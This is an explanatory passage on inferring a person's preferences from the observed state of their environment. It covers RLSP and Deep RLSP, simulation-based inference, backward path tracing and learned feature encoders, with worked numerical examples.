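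In the room with the switches, we can define the distance as the number of objects that differ and accept runs with up to three differences. Under $\theta = -1$, about one simulated run in 200,000 then matches, more than 4,000 times as often as before. But a broken vase counts as only one difference, so some of the accepted runs have a broken vase. As a result, the approximate likelihood favours $\theta = -1$ over $\theta = +1$ by only about four to one, while the exact likelihood favours it by eleven to one. Leaving the switches out of the distance would avoid this loss, but would require deciding in advance which parts of the room matter.

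Kangasrääsiö and Kaski also reduce the number of rewards that the learner has to try. Each trial takes a lot of computation, because the learner must find the best policy for that reward and then simulate it. They fit a smooth surface (a Gaussian process) to the results so far and use it to choose the next reward. In a gridworld, the exact and approximate methods both recovered the reward parameters with good accuracy, but the approximate ones scaled much better. The same approach produced a plausible range of parameters for a model of human behaviour from task completion times alone. The method requires a simulator that can sample next states, but not a formula for their probabilities, and the reward need not be a weighted sum of features. It does assume that the plausible rewards lie in a bounded region, and it must still solve a reinforcement-learning problem for each reward it tries.

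### Training once for many observations

ABC is part of simulation-based inference, a field that estimates a simulator's parameters from its output. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) describes the standard method, which draws parameters from a prior, simulates a result, and keeps the parameters if the result falls within $\varepsilon$ of the observation. Newer methods train a neural network instead.

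*Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, explains the idea with a thrown ball. The learner sees only how far the ball went and must infer the angle of the throw. A distance of 13 metres fits a low throw or a high one, but nothing in between, so the probability distribution over angles has two separate peaks. The method simulates many throws at different angles and trains a network to produce this distribution from a distance. The trained network can then handle a new distance without further simulation. This is called amortised inference, because the computation used for training is spread over all later uses.

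The same procedure could in principle work for Alice. A programmer would draw many weights $\theta$, simulate an Alice for each, and train a network to turn final states into distributions over weights. But each training example requires a policy for its own $\theta$. If finding one took an hour, 10,000 examples would take more than a year on a single machine. That would hardly be worthwhile for one room, but it might be for a company whose robots enter thousands of similar kitchens.

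Amortised inference also makes errors easier to find, because researchers can test a trained network on many synthetic observations whose true parameters they know. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) describes this as the method's most important advantage. For Alice, researchers could check whether the network's 90% ranges contain the true weights about 90% of the time. Passing this test would show that the network had learned the simulator well, but real people may still act differently from a simulated, Boltzmann-rational Alice.

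Recent work on inferring goals from images can start from much richer evidence than a single snapshot. LIRAS, the system in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025), turns a sequence of images into states, works out the action between each state and the next, and uses the states and actions to infer goals and rewards. A single snapshot provides only one state, so it is not possible to work out actions this way.

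### Starting from the observed state

Forward sampling spends most of its computation on paths that never reach the observed state. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, avoid this by building every path around that state. They borrowed the method from computer graphics, where a program renders a scene by adding up the light that travels from the lamps to the camera. Most light never reaches the camera, so the program traces rays backward from the camera until they reach a lamp.

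Their problem differs slightly from Alice's. An agent is on its way to a goal $g$, and the snapshot $s_0$ catches it somewhere along the path, with every point on the path equally likely. A longer path is therefore less likely to have been caught at any particular point. Each path splits at $s_0$ into a past and a future, and the probability of the snapshot is

$$p(s_0 \mid g) = \sum_{\text{pasts}} \sum_{\text{futures}} \frac{p(\text{past} \mid g)\; p(\text{future} \mid g)}{|\text{past}| + |\text{future}|}\; p(\text{start})$$

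where the vertical bars stand for length and $p(\text{start})$ is the prior probability of the state where the past begins. The sum includes pasts of every length, so the method needs no horizon $T$. Sampling the future is easy, because the program just simulates the agent from $s_0$ onward.

To sample the past, the program steps backward from $s_0$. At each step it lists the states the agent could have come from and picks one, favouring those from which the move would have been likely. To correct for this preference, it multiplies each sample by an importance weight, which is the probability of the move divided by the probability of the pick. Suppose the agent could have come from square A, where it makes this move 60% of the time, or square B, where it does so 20% of the time. The program needs the total, 0.8. If it picks A and B equally often, its samples are 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and 0.2/0.5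 = 0.4, which average 0.8 but vary a lot. If it picks A three times in four, the samples are 0.6/0.75 and 0.2/0.25, which both equal 0.8. The actual rule only approximates these ideal picking probabilities, so some noise remains.

The program also needs a rule for when to stop, since a past could be arbitrarily long. At each step it stops with a fixed probability, say one in ten, and again corrects with a weight, a technique called Russian roulette in graphics. A path has a 7.3% chance of stopping after exactly three steps back, so a path that does is counted 13.7 times.

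Tracing paths backward can still fail when the possible starting points are rare. If the agent set out from a red house somewhere in a city, a backward path may never reach one. The program therefore also simulates some paths forward from red houses and stores the states they pass through. When a backward path reaches a stored state, the program joins the two paths.

For tasks with a single goal state, the program can also plan without the full table of states that the exact method requires. It uses a search algorithm called A* to compute distances to the goal as it needs them, instead of solving the whole environment first.

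To check the new method, Chandra and colleagues ran it and rejection sampling with 25,000 samples each in a 4 × 4 grid and got indistinguishable results. They then compared the two methods with ten samples per goal in three kinds of task. In the first, an agent in a 7 × 7 grid is heading for one of three gems. In the second, an agent in an 8 × 8 grid needs the right key to get past locked doors. The third shows only six letter blocks, which someone was stacking to spell a word when a fire alarm interrupted. The table gives the average distance between each method's ten-sample answers and the new method's answer with 1,000 samples, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

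| Task | Rejection sampling | Path tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Gems, two possible doors | 0.063 | 0.026 |
| Gems, agent may start anywhere | 0.159 | 0.054 |
| Keys, agent holds none | 0.409 | 0.108 |
| Letter blocks | 0.985 | 0.358 |

The paper describes the method as up to 30,000 times more efficient than earlier work. That figure is the ratio of the 300,000 samples Lopez-Brau and colleagues drew to the ten drawn by the new method, not the ratio of the samples needed for equal accuracy. In the two-door grid, where the earlier method was already fairly accurate with ten samples, the error fell by a factor of about 2.5. Sampling error usually shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so the earlier method would need roughly six times as many samples to match this. The blocks task is a stronger case for the new method, because even 1,000 forward simulations sometimes produced no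 match there. But the new method's error on that task was still large, at 0.358, and ten samples seem too few.

### How people do it

These methods came partly from an interest in human reasoning, and experiments on people have given fairly consistent results. In the first of three experiments by Lopez-Brau and colleagues, 40 people looked at 23 rooms with crumbs and judged where the visitor had come from and where they were going. Their average answers had a correlation of 0.94 with the model's. A statistical model that used only surface features, such as the distance from the crumbs to each goal, reached 0.49.

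In the second experiment, another 40 people drew the path they thought the visitor had taken. The doors and goals in the drawings correlated at 0.89 with the first group's judgements, which suggests that people reach such judgements by imagining a path. In the third, people saw rooms with two piles of crumbs and judged whether one person or two had been there. The correlation fell to 0.76, and with only 15 rooms the plausible range was 0.43 to 0.91. People had the most trouble when the one-visitor and two-visitor explanations were fairly similar.

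Children also reconstruct actions from indirect evidence, according to *What happened here?*, which tests whether they can reason from a conspicuous lack of traces too. Lifting an upturned cup full of rice scatters grains on the table, but lifting one with a few large rocks under it leaves no trace. A clean table is therefore evidence that nobody lifted the rice cup, just as an intact vase is evidence that nobody walked over it.

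Chandra and colleagues ran three studies, on gems, keys and blocks, with 200 participants each. The model's answers again correlated strongly with people's, including about which blocks somebody had touched. The researchers left out some positions in the key rooms, such as squares that an agent had no reason to visit, because asking about them confused participants.

The researchers suggest that people may use a procedure like theirs, since it needs so few samples. These studies cannot establish that, because rejection sampling and path tracing converge on the same answer given enough samples. People's agreement with that answer therefore does not show which procedure they use, if they use either. The researchers propose tracking people's eye movements to find out.

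### What path tracing still requires

Path tracing removes the need to list every past or every state, but it still needs two shorter lists, one of which is the list of possible goals. The program estimates $p(s_0 \mid g)$ for each goal in turn, which is easy with three gems. But if the goal were a reward with twelve weights, each with ten candidate values, there would be $10^{12}$ possibilities. Chandra and colleagues suggest sampling the goals too, by MCMC, but leave this for future work. MCMC would work with the estimated probabilities because they are correct on average.

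The other list contains the states that could have come just before. In a grid, these are at most a few neighbouring squares, and letter blocks allow a limited number of last moves. But a physical system has a continuous range of possible previous states, and computing which of them lead to the present one is hard and often has no unique answer.

The researchers tested one such system, a pole balanced on a moving cart. A picture shows the position of the cart and the angle of the pole, and the program has to infer how fast each is moving. Rejection sampling cannot do this because a simulated run has no chance of matching the picture exactly. The researchers trained a neural network to approximate the physics in reverse, so they did not have to list previous states, and they tried 121 combinations of the two speeds. When the pole had almost fallen over, the program inferred that it was falling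 fast and that the cart was moving quickly to get back underneath it.

The answers look sensible, but the researchers did not compare them with human judgements. The task was also easier than Alice's, because the program already had the controller that was balancing the pole and only had to infer the missing speeds. Four numbers describe the cart and pole, while the Cheetah needs 17, and the learner would also have to infer the Cheetah's reward.

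## How does Deep RLSP simulate the past in continuous control?

Deep RLSP trains neural networks to predict the states that could have come before the observed state $s_0$, instead of listing them. One network predicts the last action, another predicts the state in which Alice took it, and the algorithm repeats the two predictions for as many steps as it needs. Lindner and Shah tested it on robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator commonly used as a benchmark for reinforcement learning. Like RLSP, Deep RLSP moves the weights $\theta$ in the direction that makes $s_0$ more probable, but it estimates that direction from a sample of pasts, using several approximations.

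### Splitting a past into backward steps

RLSP weights each past by its probability given the observed state. That probability can be multiplied out from either end of the trajectory. Starting from the end, it becomes

$$p(\tau \mid s_0, \theta) = \prod_{k=1}^{T} \pi^{-1}(a_{-k} \mid s_{1-k})\; \mathcal{T}^{-1}(s_{-k} \mid s_{1-k}, a_{-k})$$

The *inverse policy* $\pi^{-1}$ gives the probability of each action Alice might have taken, given the state it led to. The *inverse environment dynamics* $\mathcal{T}^{-1}$ give the probability of each previous state, given that action and the state it led to. Neither factor depends on later events, because once the learner knows the resulting state, those events add no information about how Alice reached it.

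Simulating backward gives the right answer in the two-step vase world. Suppose Alice is indifferent ($\theta = 0$) and the robot finds the vase broken. Her last action was the shortcut with probability 2/3 and the careful path with probability 1/3. If she took the shortcut, the vase was equally likely to have been whole or broken beforehand. If she took the careful path, it must already have been broken. Going back one more step always leads to a whole vase, because the world started that way. Each of the three possible pasts therefore has probability 1/3, as in the forward calculation.

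Every path sampled this way ends in $s_0$, so the program never has to discard one. At each backward step for the Cheetah, the program predicts six torques and then the 17 numbers that described the robot 0.05 seconds earlier.

Reinforcement learning programs already used backward rollouts, but to learn faster from a reward they already had. *Recall Traces* (2018) starts from a state known to be valuable and generates paths that could have led there. According to *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the program then puts these paths in forward order and trains its policy to imitate them. *Bidirectional Model-based Policy Optimization* (2020) adds a backward policy to choose the actions, because a backward model of the environment cannot produce a path without them.

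In *Forethought and Hindsight in Credit Assignment*, Chelu, Precup and van Hasselt (2020) note that a poor backward model may do little harm in that setting, because the program only updates its estimate of how good an imaginary state is. Deep RLSP is more vulnerable to a poor model because it uses the features of the imaginary states directly to estimate what Alice wants.

### From rollouts to a change in the reward

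For each backward rollout, the program adds up the features of all its states. It then takes the earliest state it reached, $s_{-T}$, and runs the current policy forward from there for $T$ steps in the simulator. The estimated slope is the average difference between the two sets of feature counts:

$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta) \approx \mathbb{E}_{\text{backward}}\left[\sum_{t=-T}^{0} \phi(s_t) - \mathcal{F}_{-T}(s_{-T})\right]$$

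The forward rollouts estimate $\mathcal{F}_{-T}(s_{-T})$, which, as before, is the feature count that Alice could expect from $s_{-T}$ onward. Lindner and Shah describe the effect as rewarding the features of the backward trajectories and punishing those of the forward ones. After the update, the policy should produce trajectories more like the backward ones.

The backward rollouts differ from the forward ones because they all begin from $s_0$, whereas the forward rollouts can end anywhere. The inverse policy learns from transitions that the forward policy produces, so the two sets of rollouts would match if the backward ones began from every state in which the forward ones end, each as often as it occurs.

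In the vase world with $\theta = 0$ and a whole vase, the backward rollouts contain no broken-vase states and the forward rollouts contain 1.25 on average, so the difference matches RLSP's exact slope of −1.25. As the weight on broken vases falls, the simulated Alice becomes more careful, more forward rollouts end with a whole vase, and the difference shrinks.

The comparison is fair because the forward rollouts start where the backward ones ended. If the forward rollouts started with a vase that was already broken, they would contain three broken-vase states whatever Alice did, and the difference in counts would not reflect her choices.

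Deep RLSP uses the inverse models' samples without the importance weights that path tracing uses to correct its backward samples. More rollouts reduce the noise in its estimate, but not the bias from errors in the inverse models.

### The training loop

Deep RLSP needs a feature function, a policy, an inverse policy and an inverse dynamics model. It does not have to learn the forward dynamics because it can run the simulator. The sizes below were used in the MuJoCo experiments.

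| Model | Training data | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Feature encoder | random behaviour, once | three layers of 512 units |
| Inverse dynamics | random behaviour, once | five layers of 1,024 units |
| Policy | practice in the simulator, after every change of reward | standard soft actor-critic |
| Inverse policy | what the current policy does, after every change of policy | three layers of 512 units |

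Training starts with a robot that moves at random. Its states, actions and next states form the initial dataset, which requires no human input. The program uses this dataset to train the feature encoder, a variational autoencoder that compresses each state into a list of numbers. It then leaves the encoder unchanged.

The program trains the inverse dynamics on the same kind of data, before it has inferred anything about what Alice wants. This network takes a state and the action that led to it and predicts how the previous state differed. *Forward-Backward Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also trains its backward model on differences, and explains that this makes the estimate more stable because differences stay within a smaller range than states and mostly centre on zero.

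The program then repeats a cycle. It first trains a policy for the current weights $\theta$ with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning method in which one network chooses actions and another estimates the reward they will lead to. The method gives the policy a bonus for randomness, so it is a natural replacement for soft value iteration, in which a Boltzmann-rational Alice gets the same kind of bonus. The match is imperfect because soft actor-critic normally plans for a long future and gives later rewards less weight, whereas RLSP assumes that Alice cared about the $T$ steps up to $s_0$ and weighted them equally.

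Next, the program trains the inverse policy on what the new policy does. One state can result from very different actions. Suppose the policy reaches a certain pose half the time with a torque of +0.8 on one joint and half the time with −0.8. A network that predicted a single Gaussian would centre it on 0, a torque the policy never uses there. Lindner and Shah therefore have the network output a mixture of five Gaussians, which can have separate peaks at the two torques.

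The program then simulates 200 trajectories backward from $s_0$ and 200 forward, subtracts the forward average feature counts from the backward ones, and moves $\theta$ a small step in the direction of the difference. If it has several observed states, it averages the differences across them. The new weights define a new reward, and the cycle repeats with a new policy.

The program keeps the states it has met in a replay buffer between cycles. The buffer initially holds random behaviour. The backward rollouts add states near $s_0$ that random behaviour may never have reached, which is where the inverse policy most needs training. But a transition from a backward rollout may be physically impossible, because a network predicted it. The program therefore puts the simulator into the earlier state, executes the action, and stores the next state that the simulator returns, so the inverse policy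 learns from real transitions even when they start from an imperfectly predicted state.

### Lengthening the past a step at a time

Deep RLSP first simulates only one step into the past. It lengthens the horizon by one step when the gradient becomes small enough or after ten updates, whichever comes first. The horizon grows to at most $T = 10$, for a maximum of 100 updates. Ten steps of the Cheetah's motion cover half a second.

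Lindner and Shah found this gradual increase crucial for performance. Over one step, the learned models have little chance to drift from what is physically possible, and a small change in the reward can make the forward and backward rollouts agree. Ten-step rollouts vary much more, so if the program began with them, it would have to infer a reward from noisy differences while its policy was still poor.

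Exact RLSP is more sensitive than Deep RLSP to the choice of horizon. When Alice's starting state is known, $T$ specifies how long she took to get from there to the observed state $s_0$, and a wrong value can make the two states incompatible. Shah and colleagues report that this often happened when they gave RLSP the wrong horizon. Deep RLSP doesn't use a starting state, so a short horizon can't cause this conflict. With a horizon of one step, it simply accounts for only the last action.

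That may be enough for a robot in steady motion. A running Cheetah repeats much the same motion every half second, and its observed state includes its velocities. It would not be enough for the apple room, where a backward rollout has to reach a time before the apples were in the basket.

### Inverse dynamics depend on Alice's habits

Forward dynamics are a fact about the environment. A vase breaks underfoot whoever steps on it. Inverse dynamics also depend on the person, as Bayes' rule shows:

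$$\mathcal{T}^{-1}(s \mid s', a) = \frac{d(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,\mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, a)}{\sum_{x} d(x)\,\pi(a \mid x)\,\mathcal{T}(s' \mid x, a)}$$

Here $d(s)$ is the probability that Alice was in state $s$ before the action, and the sum runs over every state $x$ she could have been in. Chelu and colleagues derive an equivalent formula and conclude that backward models are "tethered to a policy". They add that giving the model Alice's action as an input does not remove its dependence on the policy.

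The inverse dynamics do not always depend on the policy. *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025) uses the example of a walker on a circle who steps clockwise 80% of the time. In reverse, the walker steps counter-clockwise 80% of the time, so the reversed walk depends on the walker's policy. But an observer who knows the walker's current position and that the last step was clockwise can work out exactly where the walker was before. The walker's policy therefore affects only the inverse policy, and the inverse dynamics are the same for every walker.

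The vase world is different because two states can lead to the same next state. If the vase is broken and Alice has just taken the shortcut, it may have been whole or broken before. The probability that it was whole is 0.73 if Alice's weight is −1, 0.50 if she is indifferent and 0.27 if her weight is +1. Someone who dislikes broken vases has probably not broken one earlier, so it is more likely that her latest shortcut broke it.

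Deep RLSP trains the inverse dynamics on random behaviour and never updates them, so in this world they would always output 0.50. Suppose the current guess is $\theta = -1$, the robot finds the vase broken, and everything else in the calculation is exact. The correct slope is +0.87. With the inverse dynamics fixed at 0.50, the backward rollouts contain too many pasts in which the vase broke early, and the estimated slope is +1.05, which has the right sign but is about a fifth too large. If the vase is whole, there is no error, because a whole vase has only one possible predecessor.

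How much this matters for the Cheetah depends on how often different motions end in the same state. A leg swinging freely has essentially one possible previous state for each torque. When a foot lands and stops, it could have arrived at any of several speeds, and the best guess depends on how the robot usually moves. *Forward-Backward Reinforcement Learning* warns that it may be impossible to learn an accurate backward model that gives a single answer, even if each action has only one possible outcome. Deep RLSP's inverse dynamics model gives a single answer. In the vase world, a network of this kind that minimised its average squared error would predict that the vase had been half broken.

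Training on random data causes a separate problem, which would remain even if each pose had exactly one predecessor. A Cheetah driven by random torques seldom runs and hardly ever balances on its front leg, so the network has to predict what preceded a balancing pose from few or no examples of one. The replay buffer corrects the data for the inverse policy, but the inverse dynamics model is trained only at the start. Retraining it on the current policy's behaviour would fit Bayes' rule better, although while that policy is still poor, its behaviour is also a doubtful guide to Alice's.

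### Forgetting where Alice began

The exact probability of a past includes the probability of its starting state, but Deep RLSP's estimator does not include the starting-state distribution. Lindner and Shah point out that exact inverse models would still depend on this distribution. In their example, Alice is walking out of San Francisco airport, and an inverse policy should suggest different flights depending on whether she began her journey in New York or Tokyo. To make such distinctions, the inverse models would have to learn only from trajectories of the right length that start in the right places.

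Deep RLSP instead trains its models on more varied data, so that the training states resemble those in which it uses the models. This also allows it to vary the horizon and to work in environments where the initial state is unknown.

The lost information can weaken the inference. Suppose again that Alice is indifferent and the robot finds the vase broken. If the vase is known to have been whole at the start, the slope is +0.42. If half the backward rollouts end with a vase that was already broken, the slope falls to +0.21, because the vase also stays broken in every forward rollout from there and those rollouts contribute nothing to the slope.

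In the worst case, the program might infer that Alice never did anything. Suppose the current policy is to stand still. The inverse policy learns from that policy, so it predicts that Alice stood still too. The backward rollouts then stay at $s_0$, as do the forward rollouts that start there, and the difference is zero. The estimate would not reveal that Alice could not have produced $s_0$ by standing still. In the apple room, such a past would have two apples in the basket from the beginning, with no explanation of how they got there. RLSP would rule it out if it were given the information that the basket started empty.

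Lindner and Shah recognise this possibility but did not find it to be a problem in their MuJoCo experiments. When the starting distribution is known, they propose a heuristic that gives a backward rollout more influence on the slope if its earliest state resembles a real starting state. They tested this weighting with an ablation, which compares an algorithm with and without one of its parts. In the apple room, the heuristic would help if some backward rollouts reached an empty basket, because those would count for more. If the inverse policy never proposed picking an apple, all the rollouts would look equally unlike the true start, and reweighting them would change little.

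Resemblance is also a rough substitute for probability. A Cheetah standing still and one in the same pose moving at full speed differ in only some of the 17 numbers that describe their state, but if every episode begins at rest, only the still one could be a starting state.

### Mistaking chance for a preference

The estimator also leaves out a term that exact RLSP includes. For a complete trajectory, Shah and colleagues write the slope as

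$$\sum_{t=-T}^{0} \phi(s_t) - \mathcal{F}_{-T}(s_{-T}) + \sum_{t=-T}^{-1}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\mathcal{F}_{t+1}(s')\big] - \mathcal{F}_{t+1}(s_{t+1})\Big)$$

where $s'$ stands for the states that could have followed Alice's action at time $t$, and $s_{t+1}$ is the one that did. The last sum is the correction for luck. Lindner and Shah drop it on the grounds that it is zero in expectation.

For example, suppose it either rains or stays dry, each with probability one half, and nobody can influence the weather. The only feature is 1 for rain and 0 for dry, and the horizon is one step. The robot arrives and makes a single observation, that it is raining.

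Rain has a probability of 0.5 whatever Alice wants, so the exact slope is 0 and the robot should learn nothing about her taste in weather. In the shortened estimator, the backward rollout ends in rain and counts 1 for the observed state, while the forward rollouts average 0.5. (The earlier state appears in both counts and cancels.) The slope is therefore

$$1 - 0.5 = +0.5$$

and the program infers that Alice likes rain. The missing correction is $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$, which would have brought the slope back to zero.

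Further updates don't fix this, because a higher weight on rain cannot make it rain more often in the forward rollouts. The slope stays at +0.5 and the weight keeps growing. With the Gaussian prior from the vase example, the weight would instead settle at +0.5, not much smaller than the 0.73 that exact RLSP, with the same prior, assigned to Alice's preference for an unbroken vase.

If the robot had arrived on a dry day, the slope would have been −0.5. The error averages to zero over wet and dry days, but a robot that observes a single state sees only one kind of weather. Drawing more rollouts from that state does not reduce the error, because they all end in the same weather. Observations from 50 unrelated days would typically reduce it from 0.5 to about 0.07.

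Persistent weather makes the problem worse. Suppose each time step has the same weather as the one before with probability 0.9, and rainy and dry steps are still equally common overall. The exact slope remains zero, but after rain the shortened estimator gives +0.18 with a horizon of one step and +2.04 with a horizon of ten, about eleven times the error. The error grows because the backward rollouts now contain a long wet spell that the forward rollouts only partly reproduce.

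The correction vanishes if each action has only one possible outcome. If dust always settles, for example, it also settles in the forward rollouts, and the counts cancel. The estimator can therefore still separate what Alice did from what was certain to happen anyway. Lindner and Shah describe the dynamics of their test environments as almost deterministic, so leaving out the correction probably had very little effect there. A kitchen has more chance events, such as a late delivery or a plant that dies despite regular watering.

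With a simulator, the program could restore the term. At each step of a backward rollout, it would run the policy forward once from the state that followed and once from another state that could have followed, then compare the feature counts. With 200 backward rollouts of ten steps each, this would add about 4,000 forward rollouts per update to the 200 that Deep RLSP now runs.

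## Why are the features learned separately from the reward?

Deep RLSP trains its feature encoder once, on random behaviour, before it infers anything about what Alice wants. It would be simpler to make the whole reward a neural network and let the slope of $\ln p(s_0 \mid \theta)$ shape all of it. Lindner and Shah rejected this design because one state contains too little information to determine which features matter. They expected such a network to end up with a degenerate reward, for instance the absurd one from the vase room, which is 1 for the observed state and 0 for every other:

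$$R(s) = \mathbf{1}[s = s_0]$$

### A reward that fits too well

Suppose again that a room has one vase and 29 light switches, but that Alice now sets the switches herself and can bring about any of the $2^{30}$ arrangements in a single Boltzmann-rational choice. The robot finds the vase whole and the switches in some arbitrary pattern. If Alice cares only about the vase, she sets the switches at random, and the probability of this exact room is at most 1 in 537 million. If she gets 30 units of reward for this exact room and none for any other, the probability is above 99.9%. The second reward makes the observation more than 500 million times as likely, even though hardly anyone has such a preference.

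A prior on the size of the rewards doesn't solve this. Suppose every arrangement has its own reward, with the same Gaussian prior as before (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The best estimate is then

$$r(s) = \mathbf{1}[s = s_0] - p(s)$$

where $p(s)$ is the probability that Alice chooses arrangement $s$ under that same reward. This comes to almost exactly 1 for the observed room and about a billionth below 0 for each of the others. A room with one switch flipped is therefore as bad as a room with a broken vase, and a robot that had brushed against a switch would have no reason left to spare the vase.

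This cannot happen with fixed features. If the only feature is the number of broken vases, the same prior gives it a weight of −0.40, and the switches do not affect the reward.

Fixed features also save computation. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) trained a network on demonstrations of Atari games, froze everything except its last layer, and inferred only that layer's weights. The feature counts of each demonstration then never change, so the program computes them once and multiplies them by each new set of weights. It drew 100,000 candidate rewards in about five minutes on a laptop. Standard Bayesian IRL needed more than ten hours to draw one, mainly because it has to train a policy for each candidate. Using ranked demonstrations makes that training unnecessary.

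### What a missing feature costs

The restriction helps only if the features can express what Alice cares about. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) gives the condition for a related kind of program, which learns its features without any reward and receives its task later. Least-squares regression recovers the task's reward exactly if the reward lies in the span of the features, meaning that some weighted sum of the features equals it. If an encoder gives two states identical features, every set of weights assigns them the same reward.

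A robot-arm experiment from October 2026 demonstrates the cost. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, tried to teach an arm to avoid a laptop while carrying an open cup but not while carrying a closed one. An earlier method, Feature Expansive Reward Learning, takes in only the state of the arm and the positions of the objects. It learned the same cost for both cups, because nothing in its input distinguishes them. Networks that also received the attributes of each object did better, and two of them came close to zero error for the closed cup. (The researchers generated all the training examples themselves, so the results don't show how well other people would teach.)

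The way a feature counts something can change the inferred reward. A simpler baseline, AverageFeatures, skips the simulated past and uses the features of $s_0$ as the reward weights. In the vase room, the feature is the number of *broken* vases, which is 0 in $s_0$, so the baseline gave it no weight and did not protect the vases. Lindner and Shah expect that the baseline would have protected them if the feature had counted unbroken vases. Deep RLSP avoids this problem because it compares the observed past with what Alice might have done instead.

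### The variational autoencoder

An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder turns a state into a list of numbers, called its latent representation, and the decoder tries to rebuild the state from that list. Training needs no labels, because the state is its own correct answer. In a *variational* autoencoder (VAE), the encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each number, and the decoder receives a random draw from that range. The training loss is

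$$L = \text{reconstruction error} + c \cdot \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid s)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

where $q(z \mid s)$ is the encoder's distribution over the latent numbers $z$. The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far this distribution is from a standard Gaussian that doesn't depend on the state. It acts as a charge for every latent number that carries information.

A standard VAE weights the KL term by $c = 1$, but Lindner and Shah used $c = 0.001$. Suppose one number in the state has a variance of 1. Leaving it out adds 1 to the squared reconstruction error, while encoding it with 10% noise adds about 2.3 to the KL term. With $c = 1$, the loss is therefore lower if the encoder blurs or drops the number. With $c = 0.001$, encoding it adds only 0.0023 to the loss, so the encoder keeps it.

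The smaller weight improved reconstruction significantly. Lindner and Shah suspect that the standard penalty is too strong here because their latent space has 30 dimensions, while the Cheetah's state has only 17. An autoencoder normally has to compress its input, but this one has room to keep everything. That lowers the risk of losing information, but little forces the encoder to find the aspects of the state that matter.

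A linear reward also needs the information in a usable form. Suppose one latent number is the angle of a pole, negative to the left and positive to the right. A weight on this number can only reward leaning further in one direction. Rewarding an upright pole requires a feature something like the square of the angle. A nonlinear encoder can provide such a feature, but an encoder that copies the angle reconstructs the state just as well.

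### What reconstruction misses

The gridworlds show most clearly why reconstruction is not enough. The robot has to reach a purple door, but nothing in the data marks that location as important. Lindner and Shah did not expect an autoencoder to discover it, so for these rooms they used the handwritten features from 2019. Deep RLSP then recovered the desired behaviour in every room where exact RLSP had. This is good evidence that the backward simulation works, but it does not test the encoder. The encoder was tested only on simulated robots, whose states consist of the positions and speeds of their own bodies, so those tests did not show whether it would represent an object such as a vase.

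When the observations are images, reconstruction can miss even an obvious object, because the error depends on how much of the image the object fills. Rudolph, Chuck and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance*, trained encoders on mazes in which the agent occupies a small part of the image. A VAE could leave the agent out and still achieve a low error. When the researchers put video clips behind the maze, the VAE grouped states mainly by background.

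States can also look alike but mean different things to people. Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025), in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, report that a robot's gestures for fear and excitement involve very similar joint positions. Reconstruction gives the two gestures similar features, although people watching would not confuse them.

### The training data, and why the encoder stays fixed

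The encoder learned from 100 rollouts of a random policy. This did not work for the inverted pendulum, a pole that the program must keep upright on a cart. The pole falls almost at once under random actions, so the inverse dynamics model, which learns from the same kind of data, had no examples of balancing to learn from. Lindner and Shah added rollouts from an expert policy that balances the pole. These rollouts were not labelled as good, but they included the target behaviour that the program later had to infer, which makes the pendulum a weaker test than the other environments. Lindner and Shah suggest recordings of people playing, or exploration driven by curiosity, as other sources of data.

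In one experiment, Lindner and Shah kept training the encoder on new states as the policy improved, while also updating the inverse dynamics model. This never improved performance and sometimes reduced it significantly. They think the features changed too much and that the other networks then suffered from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns from new data. Retraining the encoder also changes what the reward weights mean. If the seventh feature measures speed before retraining and height afterward, a weight of 3 that rewarded speed now rewards height, without any new evidence. Since the experiment changed both models, it does not show whether retraining the inverse dynamics model alone would help.

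### Other ways to train an encoder

Brown and colleagues combined reconstruction with three other training signals, each meant to preserve something different. *Contrastive learning*, another common signal, pulls the features of related states together and pushes those of unrelated states apart. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022) describes a version in which related states are those that follow one another. The last column below applies each signal to a room with a vase, dust and a moving toy train.

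| What the encoder learns from | What this tends to preserve | In the vase room |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the state | all aspects, but large ones first | whatever fills most of the view |
| Predicting the action between two successive states | what the agent moves | Alice's position |
| Predicting the next state from the state and action | short-term changes, whatever causes them | her position, the vase and the train |
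| Predicting the time between two states | long-term progress | the dust, which thickens steadily |
| Pulling successive states together | what changes slowly | the dust, and whether the vase is whole |

In robotics, most visual reward models that learn from video demonstrations train their encoders to estimate how many frames separate a state from a goal, according to *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026). This suits demonstrations that make steady progress, but it is a poor fit for $s_0$, where the learner must distinguish the effects of Alice's efforts from those of the passage of time.

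Predicting the next state's features, rather than the state itself, has a known weakness, because an encoder that outputs the same numbers for every state makes the prediction trivially perfect. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) reports that features collapse in this way, and that a penalty pushing them to be orthogonal, so that they don't duplicate one another, prevents the collapse. With the penalty, this simple method was competitive with more complex ones on tasks with linear rewards.

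To keep the things Alice can control and drop those she can't, predicting actions looks like the obvious choice. Neither the dust nor the train helps to tell whether she stepped north or east. But a one-step prediction is short-sighted, since a wall affects the result of an action only when the agent is next to it. Rudolph and colleagues extend it with a distance between states:

$$d(s_i, s_j) = (1-c)\,\|\psi(s_i) - \psi(s_j)\|_1 + c\;\mathbb{E}_a\big[W(s_i, s_j; a)\big]$$

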